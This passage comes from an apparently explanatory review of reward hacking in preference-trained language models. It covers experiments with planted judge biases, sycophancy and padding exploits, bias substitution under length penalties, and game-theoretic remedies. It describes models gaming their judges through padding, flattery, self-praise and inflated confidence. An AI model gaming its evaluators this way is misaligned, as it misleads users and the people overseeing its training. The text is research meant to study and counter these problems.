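The reward has the same form as in the padding example, but here the researchers set the size of the bonus. They tested four features on each task: particular words or phrases, a polite closing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. They counted an exploit as established once the reward had diverged from the quality score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

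| Task | Rewarded feature | Training step at which the exploit took hold | Link with good answers early in training (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Polite closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular phrases | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
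| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

In the other two settings, the format on health questions and the polite closing on instructions, the model did not learn the exploit. A bonus of 0.5 is half the quality scale, so without a KL penalty the theory predicts that all eight features would appear in every answer unless they greatly reduced quality. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two missing features were too rare in the model's answers for training to pick up. That fits the theory, which predicts where training should end but not how long a particular model needs to get there.

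The last column helps explain the differences in speed. It divides the odds that a good answer contained the feature by the odds that a poor one did, during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. Self-praise had the lowest values and was the last to become established. Training for quality also spreads features that often appear in good answers, but the bonus has to counteract the quality score to spread features that appear mostly in poor ones.

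This evidence is only suggestive. It covers just six exploits, and the words with the highest odds ratio took hold later than two features with lower ones. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature was initially. Wang and colleagues attribute the two missing exploits to rarity, which may also have delayed some of the others.

The three-part format spread slowly even after the model had started using it. It took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, while the favoured phrases on health questions went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The format seems to have been hard for the model to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the right words every time, the polite closing 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time.

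The format probably spread slowly because it was hard to learn. Failed attempts earned no bonus, so at a success rate of 66%, an attempt earned 0.33 on average instead of 0.5. But the size of the expected bonus can't be the main cause, because the format still took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% when Wang and colleagues changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, which may cancel much of the effect of a larger bonus.

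Exploits took hold sooner with a larger bonus. On health questions, the favoured phrases took hold at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. If a Bradley-Terry judge used these scores to compare answers, an answer with the feature would beat an equally good one without it 57%, 62% and 73% of the time, respectively. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium would be the same in all three cases.

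Because the researchers added the bonus for self-praise themselves, they could compare the same training with and without it. Training with the quality judge alone raised the score on a set of health questions from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus as well lowered it to 36.1, below its starting point. The difference of about 11 points out of 100 is small compared with the bonus, which equals half the quality scale, so self-praise still increased the total reward.

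A pairwise judge can miss this kind of damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model judges answers in pairs, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. On a stricter instruction-following test, the self-praising model scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pairwise judge rewarded some of the habits that the planted bias had taught. Pairwise judging doesn't always hide the damage, since the self-praising model trained on health questions did worse on both kinds of test.

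### Could a plain answer beat the final policy?

None of the three experiments had the training judge compare the final policy's answers with plain versions of the same answers, so nobody knows whether a plain answer could win. Comparing them with the original model's answers doesn't settle this, because training also changes the rest of the answer. For example, the untrained Llama's sales pitches won 44% of their comparisons with the trained model's, but this doesn't show how the trained model's pitches would do without their false claims.

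Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the nearest result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They rewarded each answer by its win rate against the policy's other answers. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model exploited a separate judge well enough to beat ordinary answers from fixed baseline models more than 95% of the time. This suggests that an ordinary answer has little chance once such an exploit is established. But other models wrote those ordinary answers, and the separate judge wasn't used in training.

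The three experiments also did not test whether the final policy was stable against other versions of itself. Kenton and colleagues show how to test this in a different game, where one player writes a solution and the other criticises it. They matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Early in training, both players improved against a fixed opponent. After about 40% of training, the win rates changed little and showed no clear cycles. One would expect this near an equilibrium, but the versions they compared were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slow cycle. The same test in a pairwise preference game could show whether long, flattering and plain answers replace one another in a cycle.

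The experiments also didn't test whether an established exploit goes away when the judge improves. The control runs with an unbiased reward all started from the original model, so they show that such a reward doesn't create the exploit, but not that it removes one. A model that has almost stopped giving plain answers may take a long time to return to them, because it produces few for training to reinforce.

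In all three experiments, the judges also never changed in response to the model, except in Zhou's self-judging runs, where the judge shared the policy's training. El and Zou consulted people only once, after training had ended. Over several rounds, people might learn to discount a slogan or an unsupported claim they had seen many times, and the best response would then change during training.

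## Does removing one bias from the judge remove the exploit?

If a judge overrates a feature, the obvious fix is to subtract that feature's bonus from the score. This works completely in the padding game, because padding lowers quality by 0.2 and loses without its 0.6 bonus. In practice, a developer has to estimate the bonus, and players may have other exploits.

### Three ways to correct for length

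The most direct correction is a length penalty. In the example where both players write 600 words, each extra word lowers quality by 0.001, and the judge adds 0.6 times the logarithm of the length, L. Suppose the developer also subtracts 0.002 from the score for every word. An extra word then lowers the score by 0.003 and raises it by 0.6 / L. These effects balance at 200 words, which is the right length for that question. A penalty of 0.001 would leave the equilibrium at 300 words.

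The same penalty can be too strong for a question that needs 600 words. Suppose each of the last 300 useful words adds 0.0005 to quality. Without the penalty, players write all 600. With it, they stop at 400, and the user loses 200 useful words. At 400 words, another word adds 0.0005 in quality and 0.0015 in bonus, and the total of 0.002 equals the penalty. Subtracting the bonus itself, 0.6 × ln(L), would give the right length for both questions, but a developer rarely knows the bonus that precisely.

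Liu, Zhou and colleagues built a penalty of 0.02 per token into DPO for the later rounds of the three-round experiment described earlier. A preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one needs a lead of more than 2 points, enough to win 88% of the time, before training favours it. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 73.7% after the first round, which had no penalty, to 65.8% after the third. The penalty may not be the cause, because the results include no mathematics score for a model trained for three rounds without it.

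A length-controlled win rate corrects the measurement but does not change the training. It estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. In the example, the judge prefers a 600-word answer to a 200-word one 56.4% of the time. Length contributes 0.6 × ln(3), or 0.66, to the log-odds, and subtracting this gives 40.1%, the win rate under an unbiased judge. With real answers, the analyst has to estimate length's contribution from data in which longer answers also differ in content. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which changing only the length requested in the instructions made a model's length-controlled win rate vary from 23% to 29%.

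A developer can also subtract a feature's estimated effect from the judge's score. To correct for length, the developer scores a set of answers, fits a regression of the scores on features such as length and confidence, and subtracts the length coefficient times the length from each answer's score. On the data used for the fit, the corrected score then has no linear dependence on length when the other features are held fixed.

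Fein and colleagues make the correction inside the reward model. They separately average its internal representations of long and short correct answers, treat the difference as the direction for length, and remove that component before scoring. On a general benchmark, the correlation between length and the older DeBERTa model's scores fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users' wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

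### When another exploit takes over

Whether correcting one of the judge's biases encourages another exploit depends on how the exploits combine. Suppose a player can pad and flatter in the same answer, the effects on the score are additive, and there is no KL penalty. Then removing the padding bonus stops the padding and leaves the flattery unchanged.

The result is different if an answer can use padding or flattery but not both, perhaps because agreeing takes a sentence and padding requires a long explanation. Suppose flattery earns a bonus of 0.8 and lowers quality by 0.5, so a flattering answer scores 0.3 higher than a plain one. A padded answer scores 0.4 higher than a plain one, so both players pad. When the developer removes the padding bonus, flattery scores highest and both players switch to it. The user then gets an answer 0.5 worse than the plain one, compared with 0.2 worse under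 padding. Testing the corrected judge only on padded and plain answers would not have revealed this problem.

Lamparth and colleagues call such a shift reward bias substitution. They show that under a KL penalty it can happen even when the effects add up, because features that are correlated in the reference policy move together in training. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, each normally distributed in the reference policy with a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the weight on length and ρ the correlation between length and confidence. Removing length from the score changes average confidence by

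−ρ × a / tau

When ρ = −0.5, longer answers tend to be less confident. With a = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, removing the length bonus raises confidence by 0.3 standard deviations, even though confidence has the same weight in the score as before, because the bonus had favoured long, less confident answers. If ρ is positive, confidence falls, which may be welcome, but Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as redirection.

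Their formula applies to training on scores. In a close contest, the win rate rises by about 0.25 for each extra point of score, so the formula roughly holds for the pairwise game if you replace tau with 4 × tau.

### Why a benchmark can miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected judge on a fixed set of answers. The trained policy writes different answers, and the correction may work differently on those. Lamparth and colleagues therefore classify a correction by comparing a policy trained with the original judge to one trained with the corrected judge.

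| Change in true quality | Other biased features stay the same | Another biased feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A correction can also change class when the developer estimates the bias from different data, such as human votes instead of model verdicts.

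Their main theorem is that no score computed on the checking data can distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the data include every answer's true quality. The proof keeps the checking data, the judge and the correction fixed and varies only the reference policy. This can change the outcome because, by the formula above, removing the length bonus changes average quality by −σ × a / tau, where σ is the correlation between length and quality in the reference policy. The table keeps a at 0.3 and tau at 0.5.

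| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The checking data are identical in all four rows, so every benchmark score is identical too.

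The problem is less severe if the answers used for checking come from the reference policy. A developer who knew those answers' true quality could weight each one by e^(score / tau), as training under a KL penalty does, and estimate the outcome of training without training a model. This works when tau is large, but when tau is small, most of the weight may fall on answers too rare to appear in the sample.

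Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measurements on the two trained policies are enough to classify the outcome. This follows almost directly, because the test measures the quantities that define the classes. They recommend training briefly with the corrected judge, or using it to select the best of many answers, and repeating this with at least two reference policies. The developer should then report quality together with length, confidence and sycophancy. The test requires a reliable measure of quality, and it can't detect a shift to a feature that nobody measured.

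### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO against a reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then asked the trained models trivia questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right.

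| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the larger penalty, stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy about where they started, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length.

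The loss of accuracy is better established than the substitution, although the 41% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 29 to 52%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points with no penalty to 43 with the larger one. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase and higher confidence for 4. The researchers also didn't test whether the trained model earned more of its reward from sounding confident.

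There was little length exploitation to remove. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens, and the larger penalty pushed answers 22 tokens below their original length. The experiment shows that forcing answers to be shorter can make a model less accurate, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer removes established padding.

Sycophancy didn't change significantly, as measured by how often the model abandoned an answer when the user objected. But another analysis by Lamparth and colleagues suggests that a length penalty could increase it. They examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 109 to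 140).

That link may exist because criticism takes more explaining than approval. But the link depends on how one measures sycophancy. When the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster was not reliably associated with the length of the full answer. The data also come from finished models, so they show that a penalty could favour endorsement but not that it does.

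### Retests of published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections. They had five reward models each pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt, with and without the corrections.

One method fits a curve of score against length over a whole dataset and subtracts it from the scores. Across all the everyday instructions in the test, this reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Self-play depends on the correlation within each prompt, because answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt. Selecting answers by corrected score gave better answers for two reward models, worse answers for two and almost no change for one, with all differences under 2 percentage points.

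The other method, direction removal by Fein and colleagues, reduced the correlation within prompts to 0.04 and led to better choices for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, the corrected choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with the original ones. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison of the two methods would be more convincing.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward bias and found that none had enough evidence to establish a fully successful correction. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the retests. Twelve reported better results from a trained or selected policy but didn't measure enough other biased features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality.

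Missing evidence doesn't mean that these corrections failed, and a contaminated success may be acceptable if the gain in quality is large. Some losses were substantial, though. In one study, researchers balanced the training data so that longer answers were no more likely to be preferred than shorter ones. The reward model's accuracy on one dataset fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

### Does some exploit always remain?

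Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that correcting an evaluation one feature at a time can never remove every exploit. They assume that an answer has several qualities, that the evaluation measures only some of them, that the model responds to the evaluation, and that the model's effort is limited. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which an employee with several tasks neglects those that are hard to measure.

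In Wang and Huang's version, effort e on a quality produces g(e) of it, with diminishing returns. The designer values quality i at wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ if it measures it. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the model's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's aims. The model then divides its effort as if its weights were

measured quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

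unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

The distortion index for each quality is the model's weight divided by the designer's. Every unmeasured quality has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest possible. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than the designer would want, and that the total value of the answer falls short of the best achievable.

Suppose completeness, accuracy and candour about doubt are equally valuable, so each w is 1. Let r be 1 for whatever the evaluation measures, let λ be 0.5, and let g be the square root. Effort is then proportional to the square of the model's weight.

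| | Designer's ideal | Evaluation measures completeness | Evaluation also measures accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on completeness | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Effort on accuracy | 33% | 17% | 44% |
| Effort on candour | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| Total value | 1.73 | 1.63 | 1.67 |

Measuring accuracy makes the answer better overall but reduces the effort spent on candour from 17% to 11%. This resembles what Lamparth and colleagues call a contaminated success.

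Whether a measured quality gets too much effort depends on the other qualities' distortion indices as well as its own. Wang and Huang state that an index above 1 is enough, but if the evaluation rewarded completeness at 1.1 and accuracy at 10, completeness would have an index of 1.05 and get only 3.5% of the effort, about a tenth of the ideal.

Wang and Huang's equilibrium is one agent's best choice under a fixed evaluation, not the outcome of a game between two players. It carries over to the pairwise game if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and its score equals the weighted sum in their model, because the top-scoring answer is then the best response to any opponent. If the judge's preferences are cyclic, there may be no single best way to divide the effort. They leave settings with several agents to future work.

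The conclusion depends on unmeasured qualities competing with measured ones for effort. Such competition is plausible when a model divides limited reasoning between checking facts and polishing its prose. It is less plausible for flattery, since confirming a false belief may take no less effort than correcting it. Wang and Huang acknowledge that unmeasured qualities are neglected less when the same effort improves several qualities. Their model also assumes that the designer values every quality positively, so it can't represent padding that makes an answer worse.

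A limited evaluation doesn't have to leave a quality out either. If one overall score weighted every quality as the designer does, each r would equal its w and the distortion would disappear, although Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score measures only one dimension. The claim that exploits are inevitable therefore depends on the proof's premise that some quality always goes unmeasured, which is realistic for most open-ended tasks.

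### Correcting several biases together

A developer can try correcting several biases at once, since removing one may encourage another exploit. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) does this by editing the last layer of a reward model, which converts the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. The method first trains a small network to represent features such as length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy separately, using natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites. For each feature, it then finds the direction in the representation that varies with that feature and reduces the direction's influence on the score, while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit.

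For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each correction would change the scores. It then applies either the top correction or several. This step doesn't require knowing which answers people prefer. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models on three tests of bias.

| Test | Original | One correction | Several corrections |
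|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

A single correction produced most of the improvement, and further corrections added only about 1 to 2 points. On Arena-StyleConflict, which uses human votes, the corrected models still picked the preferred answer only about half the time. Fine-tuning the reward models on rewritten pairs, much like the earlier fix for vagueness, gained 2 to 4 points on the three tests.

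Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two models with GRPO against one of the reward models, before and after correcting it for several biases. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results for quality, from 1 to 10, and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, where lower is better.

| Model and training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
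| Qwen3-4B, original judge | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, corrected judge | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original judge | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, corrected judge | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This comes close to the test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend. The corrected judge produced less verbosity and less sycophancy than the original in both models, so reducing verbosity didn't increase sycophancy here. Quality was higher in one model and almost unchanged in the other. But these ratings don't cover confidence, which rose under the length penalty. Both models also trained against the same reward model, which had gained more from correction than the other four on two of the three tests. And the quality ratings come from a single model judge, which may share some of the reward model's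 weaknesses.

Correcting more features leaves players fewer exploits, and under a KL penalty the remaining ones may also be weaker. In the game where an answer can use only one exploit, suppose vagueness leads the plain answer by 0.1. After the developer removes the bonuses for padding and flattery, vagueness is the best exploit left. Without a KL penalty, both players use it every time. With tau at 0.1 and only vague and plain answers available, training multiplies the odds of a vague answer by 1.28, compared with 2.7 for padding.

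## Which changes to the game take away the payoff from exploits?

Correcting a judge for one feature at a time leaves any feature that nobody thought to correct open to exploitation. Researchers have therefore proposed broader changes to the game, which alter how the model trains, how much its training relies on the judge, whether the judge also learns, or what the judge sees. Such a change removes the incentive to exploit if it makes the honest answer the best response. An honest answer here is one without the exploit, such as a plain answer instead of a padded one, or a correction instead of false agreement.

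### Training methods that find the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues suggested that optimising preferences directly, without first turning them into scores, could help avoid reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers intended. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, starts from the reference policy, μ, and repeats three steps with a step size η:

1. Blend the current policy, π, with the reference policy: blend(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − η × tau) × μ(y)^(η × tau).
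2. Find each answer's win rate against the blend.
3. Make the winners more common: next(y) ∝ blend(y) × exp(η × win rate of y).

In the padding game, the padded answer's win rate is 0.099 higher than the plain answer's against any opponent. In this example, tau is 0.1, η is 2 and the reference policy pads 20% of its answers. The first blend is the reference policy itself, and step 3 multiplies the odds of padding by e^0.198, or 1.22, which raises the padding share to 23%. In the second round, the blend lowers the share to 22.7%, and step 3 raises it to 26%. The share is 38% after ten rounds and 40% after twenty, which is the equilibrium value from the earlier table. The algorithm converges as its theorem guarantees, but the resulting model pads twice as often as the reference policy.

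A language model has too many possible answers for exact updates, so in practice the model writes one answer, the blend writes another, and the judge's preference becomes the reward. In the summarising experiments, a model trained against a blend with one eighth of the weight on the reference policy beat one trained by pure self-play 59% of the time and one trained only against the reference policy 84% of the time. Munos and colleagues didn't tune each method separately, so these figures are a rough guide.

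Swamy and colleagues' self-play preference optimisation makes a model's own attempts compete, and it does not use the blend. According to Cai and colleagues, many of its successors replace explicit estimates of the win rate with simpler regression objectives. Others, such as INPO and MPO, guarantee that the last policy converges, not only the average. All of these methods still take their payoffs from the judge.

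The suggestion about reward hacking holds best where preferences form a cycle. Suppose the three types of people from the earlier example, who prefer answer 2 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 2, make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. A scoring judge trained on their choices ranks answer 1 slightly ahead, so optimising the score produces answer 1 every time. The equilibrium policy gives answers 1 and 2 with probability 35% each and answer 3 with probability 30%. If answer 1 were the flattering one, a policy trained on scores would flatter everybody, while the equilibrium policy would flatter 35% of the time.

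When the bias is consistent, preferences don't form a cycle that a mixed strategy could balance. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) tested Nash-EMA, which is related to Nash-MD and has the model play against a running average of its past versions. On a task that rewarded helpfulness, Nash-EMA won about as often against the reference policy as their own methods did, but its answers were much longer and more idiosyncratic.

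Judges that compare answers may even be easier to exploit than judges that score them. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, give a toy example in which people's preferences come from scores. A scoring judge can use every comparison involving an answer to estimate that answer's score, while an unrestricted comparing judge has to learn each pair separately. With 100 answers and 50 labels for each of the 4,950 pairs, their formulas guarantee with 95% confidence that the scoring judge is within 0.06 of every true win probability, and the comparing judge within 0.35. These are upper limits on the error, and a neural network that compares answers also shares information between pairs, so the real difference is probably smaller.

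Under any of these training methods without a KL penalty, the honest answer is a best response to every opponent only if the judge prefers it to each alternative at least half the time. If the judge doesn't, a better algorithm reaches a bad equilibrium more reliably. But if a method is known to converge and the model still pads its answers, the developer can rule out failed convergence and look for the fault in the judge.

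### Caution where the judge lacks data

Judges are least reliable on answers unlike those in their training data, and optimisation tends to find such answers. Gupta and colleagues therefore consider every judge that fits the preference data almost as well as the best-fitting one, and train the policy against the least favourable of them. For example, the best-fitting judge might give a new kind of padded answer a 70% chance of beating the honest one, while others that fit nearly as well give it as little as 20%. A cautious player assumes the 20% figure and stays honest, because honesty wins half the time against an honest opponent.

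Applied without limits, this caution backfires by pushing the player towards untested answers. Suppose answer 1 always beats answer 2 in the data, and nobody has ever compared answer 3 with anything. If the player always gives answer 1, an opponent who gives answer 3 wins every time under the least favourable judge. The player's safest policy is therefore to give answers 1 and 3 half the time each, which guarantees a win rate of 25%.

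Gupta and colleagues solve this by restricting the opponent to answers that the data cover well, which makes answer 1 the best choice again. They prove that the resulting policy's true win rate against any well-covered policy is at least

1/2 − 2 × √(C × ε)

where ε is the average disagreement between plausible judges on the data and C describes how far a covered policy may stray from the data. With C at 4 and ε at 0.0001, the policy is sure to win at least 46% of the time. With ε at 0.01, the guarantee falls to 10%, which is worth little.

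The practical algorithm trains the policy against a judge that shifts, within the limits set by the data, towards whatever hurts the policy most. Gemini 1.5 Flash compared the trained policy's answers with the reference policy's on summarising and general assistance. Quality rose quickly and didn't fall with further training, whereas standard methods either over-optimised or needed a KL penalty so strong that it limited their improvement.

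Caution makes honesty the best response when the data cover the honest answer well and leave the exploit's advantage in doubt. It doesn't help against an exploit that the data support. If the labellers preferred padding, every judge that fits the data will rank padded answers higher. Caution can also block a new answer that is better than anything in the data, although collecting comparisons on that answer would resolve the uncertainty about it.

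### Caution about the opponent

Horwitz and colleagues instead apply caution to uncertainty about the opponent's answer. In their risk-sensitive preference games, a player judges an answer by giving extra weight to the opposing answers that tend to beat it, rather than by its average win rate.

Suppose a showy answer beats padded answers 90% of the time and plain ones 25% of the time, while an honest answer beats both 55% of the time. Against an opponent who pads half the time, the showy answer is the better choice because it wins 57.5% of the time on average. But a player who judges each answer only by the half of the opponent's answers it does worst against will choose the honest one, because it wins 55% of the time there and the showy answer wins only 25%.

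Risk sensitivity doesn't remove the padding exploit. The padded answer does better than the plain one against every opposing answer, so it also does better in the worst case. With the KL penalty, its lead is still 0.099 when the player considers only the worst quarter of outcomes, and the equilibrium padding share is still 40%. Risk sensitivity therefore helps against exploits that win heavily against some answers and lose heavily to others, but only if the honest answer does better in those bad cases.

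Caution of this kind usually breaks the symmetry that lets one model train against itself, because two cautious players' valuations of a contest no longer sum to one. Horwitz and colleagues prove that self-play still works if adding a constant to every outcome changes the player's valuation by the same constant. The two players' problems then differ only by a constant, so they choose the same policy. Fast convergence also requires a KL penalty that is strong enough relative to the distortion from caution.

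They trained models on a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. An answer won only if a language model preferred it and a second model rated it safer. The table shows the average win rate against eight opponents on the worst eighth of prompts.

| Prompts | Trained on the average outcome | Trained with extra weight on bad outcomes | Trained on the worst quarter of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
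| Random | 27.1% | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Safety and helpfulness in conflict | 33.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Most severe harm | 57.2% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| Low-severity harm | 50.8% | 53.6% | 49.4% |

The evidence for better performance on difficult prompts is encouraging but mixed. The middle column shows the best of five risk-sensitive versions. The other four did worse than ordinary training on prompts with low-severity harm, and the results on random prompts are uncertain by about 10 points either way.

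The main weakness here is that training makes the player cautious about its opponent but not about the judge. Horwitz and colleagues can answer that their framework also allows caution about differences between annotators or groups of prompts. The player could then give extra weight to annotators who dislike padding, which would help if such annotators exist. In the experiments, versions that gave extra weight to difficult groups of prompts generally produced results between those of ordinary training and those of training that was cautious about the opponent.

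### Finding the equilibrium without training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and choose among its answers when a user asks a question. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) propose two ways to do this in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*. In Best-of-Nash, the reference policy generates N answers and the judge compares every pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons when N is 64. A standard optimisation program then finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to those answers, and the user gets an answer drawn from the equilibrium mixture. The second method, Nash Mirror Descent, approximates the same equilibrium through repeated small updates, which takes less computing time when N is large.

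Both methods come with a limit on the duality gap under people's true preferences. For Best-of-Nash, the gap is at most

3 × ε × C

where ε is now the judge's typical error (its root mean square error) in estimating win probabilities for pairs of the reference policy's answers. C measures how poorly the reference policy covers the possible answers. From the definition, C works out as 1 divided by the probability of the reference policy's rarest answer.

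In the padding game, the judge gives the padded answer a win rate of 59.9% against the plain one, where an unbiased judge would give 45.0%. If the reference policy pads 20% of its answers, about a third of pairs are mixed, so ε is 0.084 and C is 5. The guarantee then limits the gap to 1.26, which rules nothing out because no gap can exceed 1. The algorithm needs about 64 answers for the guarantee to apply, and with that many it will almost certainly find a padded answer and always choose it. The actual gap is 0.10, because an unbiased judge would prefer the plain answer 55% of the time and the padded one 45%.

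C is far larger for language models, because almost any particular text has a tiny probability. Even with only 1,000 equally likely answers, the guarantee is informative only if the judge's typical error is below one in 3,000.

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can do much better in the worst case. Their proof uses a judge that slightly prefers answer 1 to all others. The judge may be right, or people may slightly prefer answer 2. The algorithm gets the same verdicts in both cases, so whatever it chooses will be wrong in one of them. The same reasoning applies to training, where an algorithm can't correct a judge using only that judge's verdicts.

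In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 64 answers to each prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compared the chosen answer with a reference answer from the dataset, in both orders.

| Dataset | Model alone | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

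These are large gains for a method that needs no training, though each figure comes from only 100 prompts. A second model judge favored the chosen answers, which could be because the answers were better or because the two judges have similar preferences. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may inherit the judge's biases.

For the honest answer to win here, the reference policy has to produce it and the judge has to prefer it to the other sampled answers. The limit on the gap doesn't grow with the number of answers, N, so drawing more can't make the guarantee worse, even if it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, as happens when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many. But the guarantee is useful only if the limit is tight enough.

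### Judges that learn from their mistakes

In the proposals so far, the judge's knowledge stays fixed while the policy searches for its weaknesses. Formenti and colleagues use the same kind of search to find comparisons for people to label. They train five judges on separate parts of a preference dataset and measure disagreement by how much the judges' estimated win probabilities vary for a pair of answers. Two language models then play a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The leader tries to write an answer on which the judges will agree. The follower reads it and writes an alternative, trying to make the judges disagree as much as possible.

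With a KL penalty on both players, this game has exactly one equilibrium. The algorithm reaches it by letting the follower learn faster than the leader, so the leader always faces a near-best response. People would then label the comparisons the judges disagreed on most, and the developer would retrain the judges.

The choice of payoff matters because players can exploit the search too. Formenti and colleagues considered rewarding the follower when the judges' average estimate was close to 50%. On existing comparisons, this measure detected errors slightly better than disagreement among the judges did. But the follower could get the highest possible reward by copying the leader's answer, since every judge's estimate for two identical answers is 50%. A reward based on disagreement gives the follower nothing for copying, because the judges' estimates are all the same.

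Disagreement among the judges was a useful warning sign of error in the experiments, which used labels from a language model instead of people. The judges' average verdict was right 92.0% of the time on the tenth of held-out comparisons with the least disagreement, and 59.4% of the time on the tenth with the most. Training two small models to play the game raised the share of comparisons above a fixed disagreement threshold from 10.0% to 33.7%. The share that were both above the threshold and judged wrongly rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

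Those gains are measured per comparison generated, but labels are usually scarcer than comparisons. About 30% of the trained players' high-disagreement comparisons were errors, against roughly 44% of the untrained players' high-disagreement comparisons and 34% of the untrained players' comparisons overall. A developer with a fixed labelling budget would therefore have found more errors by labelling the untrained players' output. The trained players may still find errors that matter more, because an optimising policy is more likely to encounter them, but the experiments didn't test this. Formenti and colleagues also didn't retrain the judges on what the search had found.

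The leader's answers were unexpectedly good. The labelling model preferred them to a Nash-MD-trained model's answers 54.9% of the time, although the leader was trained only to avoid disagreement. Perhaps the answers judges agree on tend to be ordinary and sensible.

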